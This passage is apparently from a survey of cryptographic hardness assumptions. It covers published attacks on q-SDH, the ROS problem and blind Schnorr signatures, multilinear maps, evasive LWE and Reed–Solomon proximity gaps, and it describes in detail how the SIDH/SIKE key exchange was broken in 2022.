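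Cheon's 2006 paper *Security Analysis of the Strong Diffie-Hellman Problem* showed that the extra powers help an attacker. If d divides p − 1 and the attacker has g, g^x and g^(x^d), the attacker can first find x^d. There are only (p − 1)/d nonzero d-th powers modulo p, so this can be done by building two lists of about √(p/d) entries each and looking for a match. That leaves d candidates for x, and a second search of the same kind takes about √d steps.

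The toy group has p − 1 = 10, so take d = 2. The attacker sees 2, 13 and 9, which are g, g^x and g^(x²). The only nonzero squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and 2^5 = 9, so x² = 5. This means x is 4 or 7, and since 2^7 = 13, x is 7.

In a group of order p ≈ 2^256, if d = 2^20 divides p − 1 and the attacker has the first 2^20 powers, the attack takes about 2^118 + 2^10 steps instead of about 2^128, which lowers security by about ten bits. The steps in the journal version, *Discrete Logarithm Problems with Auxiliary Inputs*, are exponentiations, each taking a few hundred group operations, but later refinements removed most of that overhead.

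Ten bits hardly matter at this size, but they mattered for some systems of the time. One broadcast encryption scheme published about two powers for every user and could run on a curve with a 151-bit group order. Cheon calculated that with 2^32 users, finding the system's secret would take about 2^59 exponentiations, or 2^67 group operations, instead of 2^76 group operations. With 2^64 users, it would take 2^42 exponentiations. He recommended a group order of about 220 bits to keep 80-bit security in that case.

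Avoiding the attack by choosing a better p is hard, because a variant works with divisors of p + 1. Cheon found suitable divisors for every published curve he examined, including some that Koblitz and Menezes had suggested for pairings. For all but one of their seven curves, p − 1 or p + 1 was divisible by 2^60 or more. The attack does not seem to extend much further. In *On Generalization of Cheon's Algorithm*, Satoh (2009) tried divisors of p³ − 1 and higher analogues and found no useful gain.

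An attacker can sometimes collect the powers from a scheme whose designer assumed nothing about them. In Alexandra Boldyreva's blind signature scheme, the signer raises whatever it receives to the secret exponent x. An attacker who submits a disguised g^x gets g^(x²), and can then submit that to get g^(x³). Cheon stressed that this did not make Boldyreva's proof wrong. Her theorem did not establish that the scheme was exactly as hard to break as the underlying problem, and users choosing a concrete key size had to account for the possible gap.

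q is polynomial in the key size, so √(p/q) is still exponential and q-SDH has not been refuted as an asymptotic claim. It also does well on the equivalence test that Koblitz and Menezes prefer, since later work proved that anyone who can solve q-SDH can forge Boneh–Boyen signatures.

Other designers soon wanted assumptions with other combinations of powers for identity-based encryption, broadcast encryption and tracing pay-television pirates. Boneh, Boyen and Eu-Jin Goh gave a general theorem that covers most of these assumptions, and Boyen later called the general form the "uber-assumption". In this form, the attacker receives g raised to several polynomials in the secret values and must compute g raised to another polynomial. Under the theorem, this is hard in the generic group model unless the target polynomial can be built from the given ones using the operations the group allows.

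This saves designers from writing a new generic proof each time, but it leaves cryptanalysts with an endless family of problems. In 2017, Essam Ghadafi and Jens Groth showed that, in groups without pairings, two q-type families imply all non-interactive assumptions in which the adversary must compute specific group elements. One generalises q-SDH. Cryptanalysts can therefore concentrate on these two families, although both still grow with q.

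### Assumptions with an oracle

The LRSW assumption is named after Anna Lysyanskaya, Ronald Rivest, Amit Sahai and Stefan Wolf, who introduced it in 1999 for systems in which people use pseudonyms. The adversary is given g^x and g^y. It may submit numbers m to an oracle, which picks a random group element a for each m and returns the triple (a, a^y, a^(x+mxy)). The adversary wins if it produces such a triple, with a ≠ 1, for a nonzero m that it never submitted.

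With x = 3, y = 2 and m = 1 in the toy group, the oracle might pick a = 4 and return (4, 16, 13). Squaring each entry gives (16, 3, 8), which is another valid triple for the same m. Jan Camenisch and Lysyanskaya used this property in 2004 to build anonymous credentials. The triple is the issuer's signature on m, and the holder can disguise it differently each time she shows it, so nobody can link two uses.

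But the claim that nobody can forge these signatures is then the LRSW assumption itself, including its oracle. Formally, it is no better than Alice's assumption about her scheme, except that it came first and has supported other schemes. It also holds in the generic group model, which Alice could not claim for her assumption. No published attack has broken LRSW in a well-chosen group.

Blind signatures need a different kind of game. A bank might sign a digital coin without seeing its serial number, so that it cannot trace the coin later. Since the bank doesn't know which messages it has signed, nobody can define a forgery as a signature on a message the bank did not sign. The usual definition instead requires that an attacker who completes ℓ signing sessions cannot end up with ℓ + 1 valid signatures.

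The *one-more discrete logarithm* assumption has the same form. The adversary receives ℓ + 1 random group elements and must find all their discrete logarithms, but it may ask an oracle for the discrete logarithms of only ℓ elements of its choice. If it asks about the product of two of its elements, for example, it learns the sum of their exponents, which is one equation in two unknowns. Its ℓ queries give at most ℓ such equations, too few to determine all ℓ + 1 unknowns.

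The discrete-logarithm oracle rules out an efficient referee, so the assumption is not falsifiable under the game-based definition. In 2021, Jonas Nick, Tim Ruffing and Yannick Seurin introduced a weaker, falsifiable version, in which the adversary must show how it built each queried element from the ones it received. The referee chose the exponents of the received elements, so it can compute the answer. The original assumption had been in use for about twenty years before anyone gave a correct proof, also in 2021, that it holds in the generic group model.

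### How ROS fell

The security of Claus Schnorr's blind signatures also depends on a problem that doesn't involve a group. The signer has a secret key x and a public key X = g^x. She sends R = g^r for a random r, the user replies with a challenge c, and she returns s = r + cx modulo the group order p. If c is the hash of R and the message m, then (R, s) is a signature on m, which anyone can verify by checking that g^s = R·X^c. An honest user disguises R and c so that the signer cannot recognise the signature later, but an attacker can skip this step.

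An attacker with several sessions open can combine the signer's replies, because any weighted sum of them is a valid reply for the commitments R and challenges combined with the same weights. To gain an extra signature, the attacker has to make the weighted sum of the challenges equal the hash for the extra message, while each challenge is also the hash of a real message. That gives ℓ + 1 equations for ℓ challenges. Schnorr called the problem of solving them ROS, for "random inhomogeneities in an overdetermined, solvable system of linear equations".

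Schnorr himself debated whether ROS was hard when he introduced it in 2001, as Orrù (2022), in *On the (in)security of ROS*, recalled in a talk. David Wagner found a subexponential algorithm in 2002. Then in 2020, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, in *On the (in)security of ROS*, solved the problem in polynomial time once ℓ exceeds log p. Their attack on blind Schnorr signatures is short:

1. The attacker opens ℓ sessions and receives R₁ to R_ℓ. For each session it prepares two messages, which give it two possible challenges, uᵢ and vᵢ.
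2. It chooses the weights so that session i contributes 0 to the sum if it sends uᵢ and 2^(i−1) if it sends vᵢ. The weight on cᵢ is 2^(i−1)/(vᵢ − uᵢ), and a constant, which the attacker offsets with a power of X, does the rest.
3. It combines the commitments with these weights into R*, and hashes R* together with the extra message. Call the result y.
4. It writes y in binary. The digits tell it which of the two challenges to send in each session, and the weighted sum then equals y.
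5. It combines the signer's replies with the same weights and has a signature on the extra message.

With p = 11, four sessions are enough because 2^4 exceeds 11. Suppose the pairs of challenges are (3, 5), (2, 9), (7, 8) and (1, 4), and the extra message hashes to 6. Since 6 = 2 + 4, the attacker sends the second challenge of the pair in sessions two and three and the first in the others, which gives 3, 9, 8 and 1.

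On 256-bit curves, the attack takes a few seconds with 256 open sessions. With 128 sessions it takes about 2^32 steps, and with 16 it takes about 2^55 steps to produce a forgery. Large web servers handle millions of sessions at once. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) lowered the number of sessions needed for a polynomial-time attack to about 0.725 log p, and their attack takes seconds on the same curves with 192 sessions.

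Besides blind signatures, the attack applied to CoSi and an early version of MuSig, which let several parties sign together, and to the original version of FROST, which lets any large enough subset of a group sign. In these schemes a dishonest participant can see the honest parties' commitments before choosing its own. FROST's designers changed it in July 2020 so that each signer's commitment depends on everyone else's. Benhamouda and colleagues had also listed Anonymous Credentials Light as affected, but in a 2024 correction they said the attack does not extend to it.

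The attack on ROS did not affect the one-more discrete logarithm assumption. Georg Fuchsbauer, Antoine Plouviez and Seurin had proved blind Schnorr signatures secure in an idealised model, assuming both that assumption and ROS. ROS had seemed acceptable by the tests in earlier sections, since anyone could check a solution, dozens of protocols depended on it, and it was not tied to a particular scheme. It stood for almost twenty years, despite a known subexponential attack, until a half-page argument showed that it was false.

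Fuchsbauer and his co-authors also proposed a variant of the scheme that depends on a modified ROS problem. The new attack does not apply to it, but Benhamouda and colleagues warned that the modified problem had received little cryptanalysis. They listed Boldyreva's scheme among the alternatives, though Cheon's method reduces its security by a few bits.

### Assumptions made for obfuscation

A *multilinear map* would make many constructions possible. It can multiply many hidden values, rather than only two as a pairing can, and then reveal whether the result is zero. Sanjam Garg, Gentry and Halevi proposed the first candidate in 2013, and a candidate obfuscator that used it appeared within months. Two other designs followed, one based on arithmetic with large integers and one on lattices, each with its own new assumptions.

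All three designs hide values behind small random errors, and their weak point was the test for whether a hidden result is zero. When the result is not zero, the test outputs a large number that looks random. When it is zero, the output is too small to wrap around the modulus and therefore gives an exact equation in the designer's secrets. In a *zeroizing* attack, an attacker who gathers enough of these equations can solve for the secrets with linear algebra.

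Cheon and four co-authors used encodings of zero to recover all the secrets of the integer-based design. By the end of 2015, researchers had published attacks on all three designs as used for their original purpose, key exchange among many parties. Encodings of zero are harder to get from obfuscators, and some obfuscators survived a little longer. In 2016, Eric Miles, Sahai and Mark Zhandry broke several that used the first design.

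Meanwhile theorists worked to need less from the map. They reduced the number of multiplications that an obfuscator requires, step by step, until ordinary pairings were enough. In August 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai built indistinguishability obfuscation from four assumptions that all predate the project, each of which must hold against subexponential attackers:

- a decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption in groups with pairings
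- LWE
- a relative of LWE in which a few equations have completely random errors and the rest are exact
- the existence of a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

A year later they removed LWE from the list. Cryptographers had studied each of these problems for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, and each is a decision problem for which an efficient referee can check whether an attack succeeds. Made-to-measure assumptions were a useful intermediate step in this case, because few people would have searched for the 2020 construction if the broken candidates had not suggested that obfuscation was possible.

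A large quantum computer would break the pairing groups the construction uses. Many theorists therefore want to build obfuscation and related tools from lattices alone, and have turned to another new assumption to do so.

### Evasive LWE

Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary introduced evasive LWE independently in 2022. *Evasive LWE Assumptions* (Brzuska, Ünal and Woo, 2024) explains the problem it addresses. Some advanced schemes publish LWE equations and also have to publish certain short combinations of them. The earlier equations modulo 17 included 2x + 7y ≈ 8 and 5x + 9y ≈ 9. Adding them gives 7x + 16y ≈ 0, with an error of 1, the sum of the two original errors. Anyone with a short combination can always produce a new approximate equation this way. Evasive LWE is, roughly, the assumption that short combinations have no other use.

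To state it exactly, let B be a random matrix, s the secret and e a vector of small errors. An efficient sampler picks a matrix P and some auxiliary information, and K is a matrix of small numbers with BK = P modulo q. The assumption is an implication:

- *If* sB + e and sP + e′ look random to anyone who sees B, P and the auxiliary information, where e′ is a fresh error,
- *then* sB + e still looks random to someone who also has K.

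The premise uses fresh errors, but an attacker with K can compute (sB + e)K = sP + eK, where the errors eK come from the same e every time. If the attacker can cancel the part containing s, it gets exact equations for e, much as in the attacks on multilinear maps.

Evasive LWE makes this claim for every sampler, so one bad sampler is enough to refute it, if someone can show that the premise holds for that sampler. The assumption is most vulnerable in its *private-coin* form, where the sampler may hide its random choices from the attacker. The auxiliary information could then contain an obfuscated program that recognises LWE equations but runs only for someone who supplies K. The premise holds because the program is useless without K, but an attacker who is given K can use it to recognise the equations. *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE* (Huang, Hung and Yamada,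 2025) reports that such attacks had already made people consider the general private-coin form quite implausible.

Döttling, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE*, found a direct counterexample to all known private-coin variants, which they describe as a zeroizing attack. It needs no obfuscation, so it is now harder to defend the assumption by replying that no real scheme publishes such a strange program. In the *public-coin* form, the attacker sees the sampler's random choices, which makes a trap harder to hide, but Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Evasive LWE*, found counterexamples to that form too.

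These results refute general statements and do not by themselves break a scheme, since each scheme uses one particular sampler. Researchers have responded by narrowing the assumption. Brzuska, Ünal and Woo defined three narrower classes that avoid the counterexamples they knew of. They showed that two earlier security proofs still work under the new definitions and argued that Tsabary's can probably be repaired. Agrawal and colleagues likewise proposed "safety zones". Narrowing is reasonable, but it ties the assumption more closely to the schemes that need it, and if it goes far enough the assumption becomes a claim about a single scheme. Each class was also defined only after the latest counterexamples, so it has had less time to be tested than the original assumption.

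### Proximity gaps

The made-to-measure claims on which the most money depends are about error-correcting codes rather than computation. Blockchain companies use STARKs, a family of SNARKs that need only a hash function, to prove that they processed large batches of transactions correctly. The prover writes its computation as long lists of numbers. If it is honest, each list is a word of a *Reed–Solomon code*, which means its entries are the values of one low-degree polynomial. The verifier reads a few entries to test whether a list is close to such a word.

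To save work, the verifier tests f + z·g for a random z instead of testing the lists f and g separately. This is safe only if bad lists rarely combine into good ones. For a toy example, suppose the valid lists modulo 11 are those with all entries equal, and let f = (0, 1, 4) and g = (0, −1, −2). Neither has two equal entries, but f + z·g = (0, 1 − z, 4 − 2z) has two equal entries when z is 1, 2 or 3. A verifier that accepts two equal entries out of three will be fooled with probability 3/11.

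A code has *proximity gaps* up to some distance if there are few such exceptional values of z whenever f and g are not both close to the code in the same places. In practice z comes from an enormous range, so a few thousand exceptions would do no harm.

The length of the proofs depends on how far from the code this remains true. For a code in which any two words differ in at least 15/16 of their entries, theorists had proved that proximity gaps hold for distances up to 3/4, known as the Johnson radius. A list that far from the code passes a check at one random position with probability 1/4, so the verifier needs 64 checks to bring the chance of error down to 2^−128. If proximity gaps held almost all the way to 15/16, a list at that distance would pass each check with probability about 1/16, and 32 checks would be enough. Researchers conjectured that proximity gaps do hold that far, with a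 number of exceptions polynomial in the length n of the list, and many companies set their parameters accordingly.

In November 2025 several groups refuted versions of the conjecture within days of each other. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three versions that various proof systems relied on. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, showed that no fixed power of n bounds the number of exceptions for all codes. Four of these five researchers had helped to state the original conjecture, and three of them worked for StarkWare, a company that sells STARKs.

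In the example with 15/16, they showed that the number of exceptions jumps from about n to nearly n² as the distance passes the Johnson radius. The refutation is only partial because their construction needs codes with more and more redundancy to force higher powers. For n^10, any two codewords must differ in all but one in 4,096 of their entries. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, later gave a simpler counterexample very near the conjectured limit, for codes over a natural and convenient choice of evaluation points. However, Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, proved that proximity gaps hold up to the limit if the evaluation points are random.

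These refutations reduced the security that users can rely on, but they did not let anyone steal money, because a cheating prover would also have to turn a bad pair of lists into a proof of a false claim. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote that each refuted conjecture removes some bits of security, so an advertised 100 bits might really be 80. He set teams building Ethereum provers a target of 128 bits by the end of 2026, without relying on conjectures.

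The Ethereum Foundation has also offered a prize, nominally a million dollars, for settling the remaining questions, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews. In August 2026 the foundation added a public contest, which it announced in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Entrants use AI agents to raise the proven security of one test problem towards 128 bits, and a proof checker verifies each entry. Unlike in Naor's challenges, entrants win by proving a claim instead of breaking it.

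The conjecture would have passed Goldwasser and Kalai's win-win test. Crites and Stewart, as well as Ben-Sasson and colleagues, proved that progress on proximity gaps beyond the Johnson radius would also bring progress on list decoding, the much older question of how many code words can lie close to a given word. Because the conjecture wasn't tied to any one scheme, it attracted good mathematicians, who found that it was false.

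### Where the attacks begin

Several of these attacks begin to work at almost exactly the parameters where a proof stops applying. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern had proved a close relative of blind Schnorr signatures secure, but only for a small number of parallel sessions, and the ROS attack needs a larger number. Proximity gaps stop holding in their strongest form right at the Johnson radius. Boneh and Boyen's generic lower bound for q-SDH falls as q grows, by about as much as Cheon's algorithm saves. In each case users could have stayed within the proven range by accepting fewer sessions, longer proofs or larger groups, which the unproved part of the claim was meant to avoid.

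Evasive LWE and the multilinear maps had no such region to fall back on. In both, the attacker received something extra, a zero test or a short combination, which the designers believed was useless except for its intended purpose. That belief is hard to support with evidence because it covers every use anyone might think of.

Most of the made-to-measure assumptions that have held are in ordinary elliptic curve groups: LRSW, one-more discrete logarithm, and q-SDH with Cheon's correction to the key sizes. All three have proofs in the generic group model. Such a proof does not guarantee security, since obfuscators based on multilinear maps had proofs in a similar model and were attacked using the numbers that the model left out. The proofs have been better evidence on elliptic curves, where no such attack is known. A large quantum computer would break all three assumptions.

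## How the assumption behind SIKE was broken

Elliptic curves also have a use that Shor's algorithm does not threaten. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a key exchange called SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman), in which the secret is a route from one curve to another instead of an exponent. A version called SIKE became a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest to choose quantum-resistant cryptography. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to recover SIKE's keys in about an hour on one processor core.

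### Isogenies and their graph

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that serves as zero. A geometric rule adds any two points to give a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another, given by ratios of polynomials, that preserves addition, meaning the image of P + Q is the image of P plus the image of Q.

For example, modulo 11, the map that sends (x, y) to (y²/x², y(1 − x²)/x²) is an isogeny from y² = x³ + x to y² = x³ + 7x. It sends both (5, 3) and (9, 10) to (3, 9). Its degree is 2 because it merges points in pairs. The points that an isogeny sends to zero form its kernel, which here consists of (0, 0) and the zero point. Anyone who knows the kernel can compute the isogeny with Jacques Vélu's formulas, and the computation is fast when the degree is a product of small primes.

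SIDH uses supersingular curves, which are rare. For a prime p there are about p/12 of them, not counting copies that differ only by a change of coordinates. We can draw them as a graph, with a dot for each curve and a line for each isogeny of degree 2. Three lines then leave every dot, counting repeats, or four if we use isogenies of degree 3 instead. The graph has about 72 dots when p = 863, and about 2^430 with the smallest prime proposed for SIKE. A fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere in the graph.

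The isogeny problem is to find an isogeny between two given curves. According to Castryck (2023) in *Breaking SIKE*, the best general algorithms are exponential, and quantum computers do not seem to help.

### The key exchange

Isogeny key exchange existed before SIDH, but it was slow. Anton Stolbunov's system used ordinary (non-supersingular) curves and needed 229 seconds for one exchange. Andrew Childs and colleagues found a quantum algorithm that recovers its keys in subexponential time. In *Towards quantum-resistant cryptosystems from supersingular elliptic curve isogenies*, De Feo, Jao and Plût reported about 60 milliseconds with supersingular curves, to which Childs's algorithm does not apply.

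Alice and Bob each take a secret walk, and each must then repeat it from where the other stopped. Directions have consistent names on ordinary curves, so "take the same turns again" makes sense there, but they have no such names on supersingular curves. Jao and De Feo solved this problem by publishing the images of a few points, which Alice and Bob use to work out which turns to take from the new starting place.

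Everyone uses a prime p = 2^a·3^b − 1, with 2^a and 3^b about equal, and a fixed starting curve E. Every point of E that becomes zero when multiplied by 2^a is a sum of multiples of two public points, P_A and Q_A. Every point that becomes zero when multiplied by 3^b is likewise a sum of multiples of two other public points, P_B and Q_B.

1. Alice picks a secret number s and computes P_A + s·Q_A. The multiples of this point are the kernel of an isogeny φ_A of degree 2^a, which takes her to a new curve E_A in a steps of degree 2.
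2. Bob picks a secret t and uses P_B + t·Q_B in the same way. His isogeny φ_B takes him to E_B in b steps of degree 3.
3. Alice publishes E_A, φ_A(P_B) and φ_A(Q_B). Bob publishes E_B, φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A).
4. Alice computes φ_B(P_A) + s·φ_B(Q_A). This is the image of her own secret point on Bob's curve, so she can use it as the kernel of a second walk, from E_B. Bob does the same from E_A.

Both parties arrive at the same curve, up to a change of coordinates, because the two secret points together generate the kernel of each complete route. They derive the key from the curve's j-invariant, a number that does not depend on the coordinates.

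### What SIDH assumed

An eavesdropper who wants Bob's secret has to solve a more specific problem than finding a path between two curves. The assumption is that when φ is a random isogeny of degree 3^b, chosen as Bob chooses his, no efficient algorithm given E, E_B, P_A, Q_A, φ(P_A) and φ(Q_A) can recover φ with more than negligible probability. The key exchange also needs the slightly stronger assumption that nobody can find the shared curve by another method.

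Because φ respects addition, the two extra images determine φ on every combination of P_A and Q_A, a total of 4^a points. Jao and David Urbanik proved in 2018 that the images of 4d + 1 points are enough to determine an isogeny of degree d. Here d is about 2^a, so the public values give far more images than are needed to determine Bob's isogeny. That alone does not break the scheme, since a public RSA modulus also determines its prime factors. Security depended on whether anyone could compute the isogeny from the public values.

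The form of the assumption was nearly faultless. The adversary receives one input and gives one answer, which a referee who chose the secret can check efficiently. The answer is also unique, so Goldwasser and Kalai's classification makes this a 1-search assumption, like factoring.

The assumption also had public challenges of the sort Naor wanted. Costello (2021) announced $55,000 in prizes for solving two small instances, $IKEp182 and $IKEp217, which the SIKE team rated well below 64 bits of security. He urged the designers of other schemes to publish similar challenges. Under the rules in Microsoft (2021), a solver had to submit an answer whose hash matched a published value, along with a detailed account of the algorithm and computing power used. Requiring this account avoids a weakness of the RSA numbers, whose factors do not show how anyone found them.

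The weakness of SIKE's assumption was its dependence on the scheme. Kutas and Petit (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, point out that mathematicians had long studied how to compute isogenies, but that the version of the problem with extra points occurs only in SIDH and its variants. Someone who trusted SIKE because the isogeny problem was old and natural was relying on the hardness of a related but different problem.

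### July 2022

NIST kept SIKE as an alternate candidate in 2020. On 5 July 2022 it chose a lattice scheme, Kyber, as its first standard for key exchange and moved SIKE to a fourth round for further study. It wanted a second scheme with a different hardness assumption in case Kyber's failed.

According to *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best general attack at the time took about p^(1/4) steps, or p^(1/6) on a quantum computer. It works by walking half of the route from each end and looking for a curve that both searches reach. This takes about 2^108 steps for SIKEp434, the smallest proposed version (a = 216, b = 137), and about 2^54 for the larger prize instance.

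Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 prize for that instance on 22 July. Their paper appeared on 30 July.

### Gluing two curves together

The attack works with surfaces instead of the graph of curves. For two curves C and E_B, the pairs of a point on C and a point on E_B form a surface, the product C × E_B. There are also isogenies between surfaces, which an attacker can follow to walk from one surface to another. Almost none of the surfaces on such a walk are products of two curves. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives about p³/2880 surfaces that are not products and p²/288 that are. A walk that starts at a product therefore has only about a 10/p chance of ending at another product by accident.

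In 1997, Ernst Kani had proved when such a walk does end at a product. Suppose two isogenies start at the same curve, one ending at C and the other at E_B, and their degrees have no common factor and add up to N. Then the points of order N on C can be matched with those on E_B so that gluing the curves along the matched points gives a product again.

This theorem gives a test for whether a guess about Bob's route is right. To run it, Castryck and Decru (2022) proceed as follows:

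1. Guess the first digit or digits of Bob's secret t in base 3. The guess leads from E to some curve E₁. If it is right, the rest of Bob's route is an isogeny from E₁ to E_B of degree 3^k, where k is the number of digits left.
2. Construct another isogeny from E₁ to some curve C, of degree c = 2^n − 3^k, where n is at most a. The two degrees now add up to 2^n.
3. Glue C to E_B. The attacker knows which points to match because Bob published the images of P_A and Q_A.
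4. Follow the n steps between surfaces that this gluing prescribes.
5. Compute a determinant that is zero exactly when the last surface is a product. If it is zero, the guess was almost certainly right.

For instance, if the remaining degree is 27 and the points have order 32, the auxiliary isogeny in step 2 needs degree 32 − 27 = 5. Such isogenies are easy to build from SIKE's starting curve because it has a known map to itself, of degree 4, that is not multiplication by an integer. Combining this map with multiplication by integers gives maps of every degree of the form u² + 4v², and 5 = 1² + 4·1². When the difference does not have this form, the attacker can use a smaller n or guess several digits at once.

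For SIKEp434, the attacker guesses the first two digits together, in at most nine tries, and then finds each remaining digit with at most two tests, since it has only three possible values. If partial guesses could not be tested, the attacker would have to search about 3^137 secrets or use a meet-in-the-middle attack. Larger keys could not make the scheme secure, because the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of digits, although each test takes more computation.

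### From an hour to seconds

Castryck and Decru published their program with the paper, but it ran in Magma, an expensive closed-source system that most cryptographers could not use. A group including Giacomo Pope and Rémy Oudompheng rewrote it for SageMath, which is free, and made it faster. Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, compares the two versions:

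| Instance | First program | SageMath version, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 (prize) | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 hours |

The first program took about four minutes to solve the smaller prize instance, which Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto had solved separately. By October 2023, Castryck had reported that attacks could break every proposed size of SIKE in seconds on a laptop.

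The first attack relied on the special starting curve, so an obvious repair was to use a different one. Castryck and Decru had already noted that this would not help with any known way of publicly generating a curve, because such methods also reveal a path back to the special one. On 9 August Maino and Martindale (2022) announced an attack that needs no special knowledge of the starting curve. It did not run in polynomial time, but they expected it to break the larger prize instance on a regular computer. Luciano Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project with similar ideas, so the two discoveries were not entirely independent.

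A day later, Damien Robert submitted a proof that SIDH can be broken in polynomial time from any starting curve. His attack, described in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (Robert, 2022), does not rely on guesses or unproved heuristics.

Let φ be a secret isogeny of degree d from E to E′, and let φ̂ be its dual, an isogeny back from E′ to E for which φ̂(φ(X)) = d·X. Suppose that the public points P and Q have order N, and that N − d is a square, m². Consider the map between surfaces

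Φ(X, Y) = (m·X + φ̂(Y), m·Y − φ(X)).

The attacker cannot compute Φ from this formula, because it contains φ. But Φ sends the public pair (m·P, φ(P)) to (m²·P + d·P, m·φ(P) − m·φ(P)) = (N·P, 0), which is zero, and it sends the pair for Q to zero as well. These two pairs generate the kernel of Φ, which is enough for the attacker to compute Φ. The attacker can then evaluate the secret isogeny φ at any point X, because Φ(X, 0) = (m·X, −φ(X)).

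In SIKE, 2^a − 3^b is almost never a square. But every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, and Robert used this fact to build a similar map from four copies of each curve, in eight dimensions. Maino, Martindale and colleagues recovered the secret in a similar way in two dimensions in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). In favourable cases, their attack needs one computation with surfaces instead of one for each digit of the secret.

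### Warnings about the extra points

The designers, De Feo, Jao and Plût, knew that the extra points were unusual and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published anything similar. They believed that the points did not make the isogeny easier to find, but said that their new assumptions needed further study and time.

Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the points reveal the secret if the parameters are unbalanced, meaning the order of the published points is much larger than the degree of the secret isogeny. Victoria de Quehen and six co-authors, including Petit, later extended his method to more parameters. SIKE's two degrees were nearly equal, so neither attack affected it. Another group used the points to attack users who keep the same SIDH key for many exchanges, but SIKE was designed to let people keep long-term keys safely.

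In *How to not break SIDH*, Martindale and Panny (2019) list several ways of using the extra points to attack SIDH, including Petit's method with balanced parameters, and explain why each seems to fail. They hoped to save others time. Both later helped write *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

Before July 2022, nobody had made enough progress on the pure isogeny problem to threaten SIKE, but attacks on the problem with extra points had been improving since 2017. The extra points were the same kind of weakness as the zero test in multilinear maps and the short combinations in evasive LWE.

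### What survived

The attacks need the images of points under the secret isogeny. The pure isogeny problem does not provide these images, and it remains hard as far as anyone knows. The key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign do not publish them either, so the attacks do not apply to those schemes. CSIDH does not need the images because its steps can be taken in either order. However, this property brings back the older quantum threat, and Robert notes that a subexponential quantum attack on CSIDH is known.

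Some designers tried to repair SIDH by hiding the images. In M-SIDH, Bob multiplies both published points by a secret number λ. An attacker can still learn λ² modulo N from a pairing, so the designers chose an N with many different prime factors, which leaves too many square roots to try. But if the starting curve has a known small map to itself, the attacker can consider the round trip that goes back along Bob's secret route, applies this map, and returns. λ cancels on the round trip, so the earlier attack works on it when N is large enough. Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren found a variation that breaks further instances.

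Robert also made the attack useful to designers. Cryptographers used to describe an isogeny as a chain of small steps, which works only if its degree is a product of small primes. They can now give its degree d and the images of two points of suitable order N greater than 2√d, and anyone can use Robert's method to evaluate the isogeny at other points. Designers soon used this to build new schemes, including SQIsignHD, a variant of SQIsign. The method also sped up counting the points on some curves and computing with their endomorphisms, which are maps from a curve to itself.

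The assumption did better on Goldwasser and Kalai's win-win test than its narrow origin suggested. Sutherland, a number theorist, called the attack an exciting and welcome result two days after it appeared.

SQIsign has since become the main hope for using isogenies in practice. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), published on 14 May, lists it among the nine. flyingpenguin's *NIST Announces Third Round Post Quantum Signatures* describes it as the isogeny-based candidate, with very small signatures. The round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026), so a decision before 2028 is unlikely. HAWK, another of the nine, left the competition in July 2026 after an attack.

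### Success or near miss

The break of SIKE was arguably a success for public review. NIST was unsure about the scheme, so it had set it aside for more study instead of standardising it. The designers had stated an exact problem, Microsoft had offered money for solving it, and within days of the break anyone with a laptop could confirm the result. The break did not require users of Kyber to replace anything.

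But the timing of the break was partly luck. SIKE had passed three rounds of review, and NIST advanced it only 17 days before Castryck and Decru claimed the prize. No published attack would have stopped NIST from choosing SIKE over Kyber that month. An early break also helps only if the first person to find it publishes it.

A less comfortable reading is that specialists missed a theorem that was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. Galbraith's *Kani for beginners* shows that the square of four curves in Alice and Bob's SIDH exchange is exactly what Kani had studied as an "isogeny diamond configuration". Kani was counting certain curves of genus two and had no reason to think about key exchange. According to Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*, Jao told reporters that the attack's approach was "really unexpected"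 and attributed the oversight to cryptographers' imperfect command of pure mathematics.

The second reading seems to me more important for judging assumptions, because it changes how much eleven years of study should count as evidence. The people who attacked SIDH were capable and looked in the right place, as Martindale and Panny's list shows, but they were few and came from similar backgrounds. Factoring has attracted a much wider range of mathematicians, so each year of its record is stronger evidence of hardness. Even so, Castryck asked after the break whether people were underestimating the risk of a similar surprise for factoring and discrete logarithms. He advised protecting long-term secrets with two different systems together, so that an attacker must break both, and building software that lets a broken scheme be replaced quickly.

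## What years of study are worth: lattice assumptions up to late 2026

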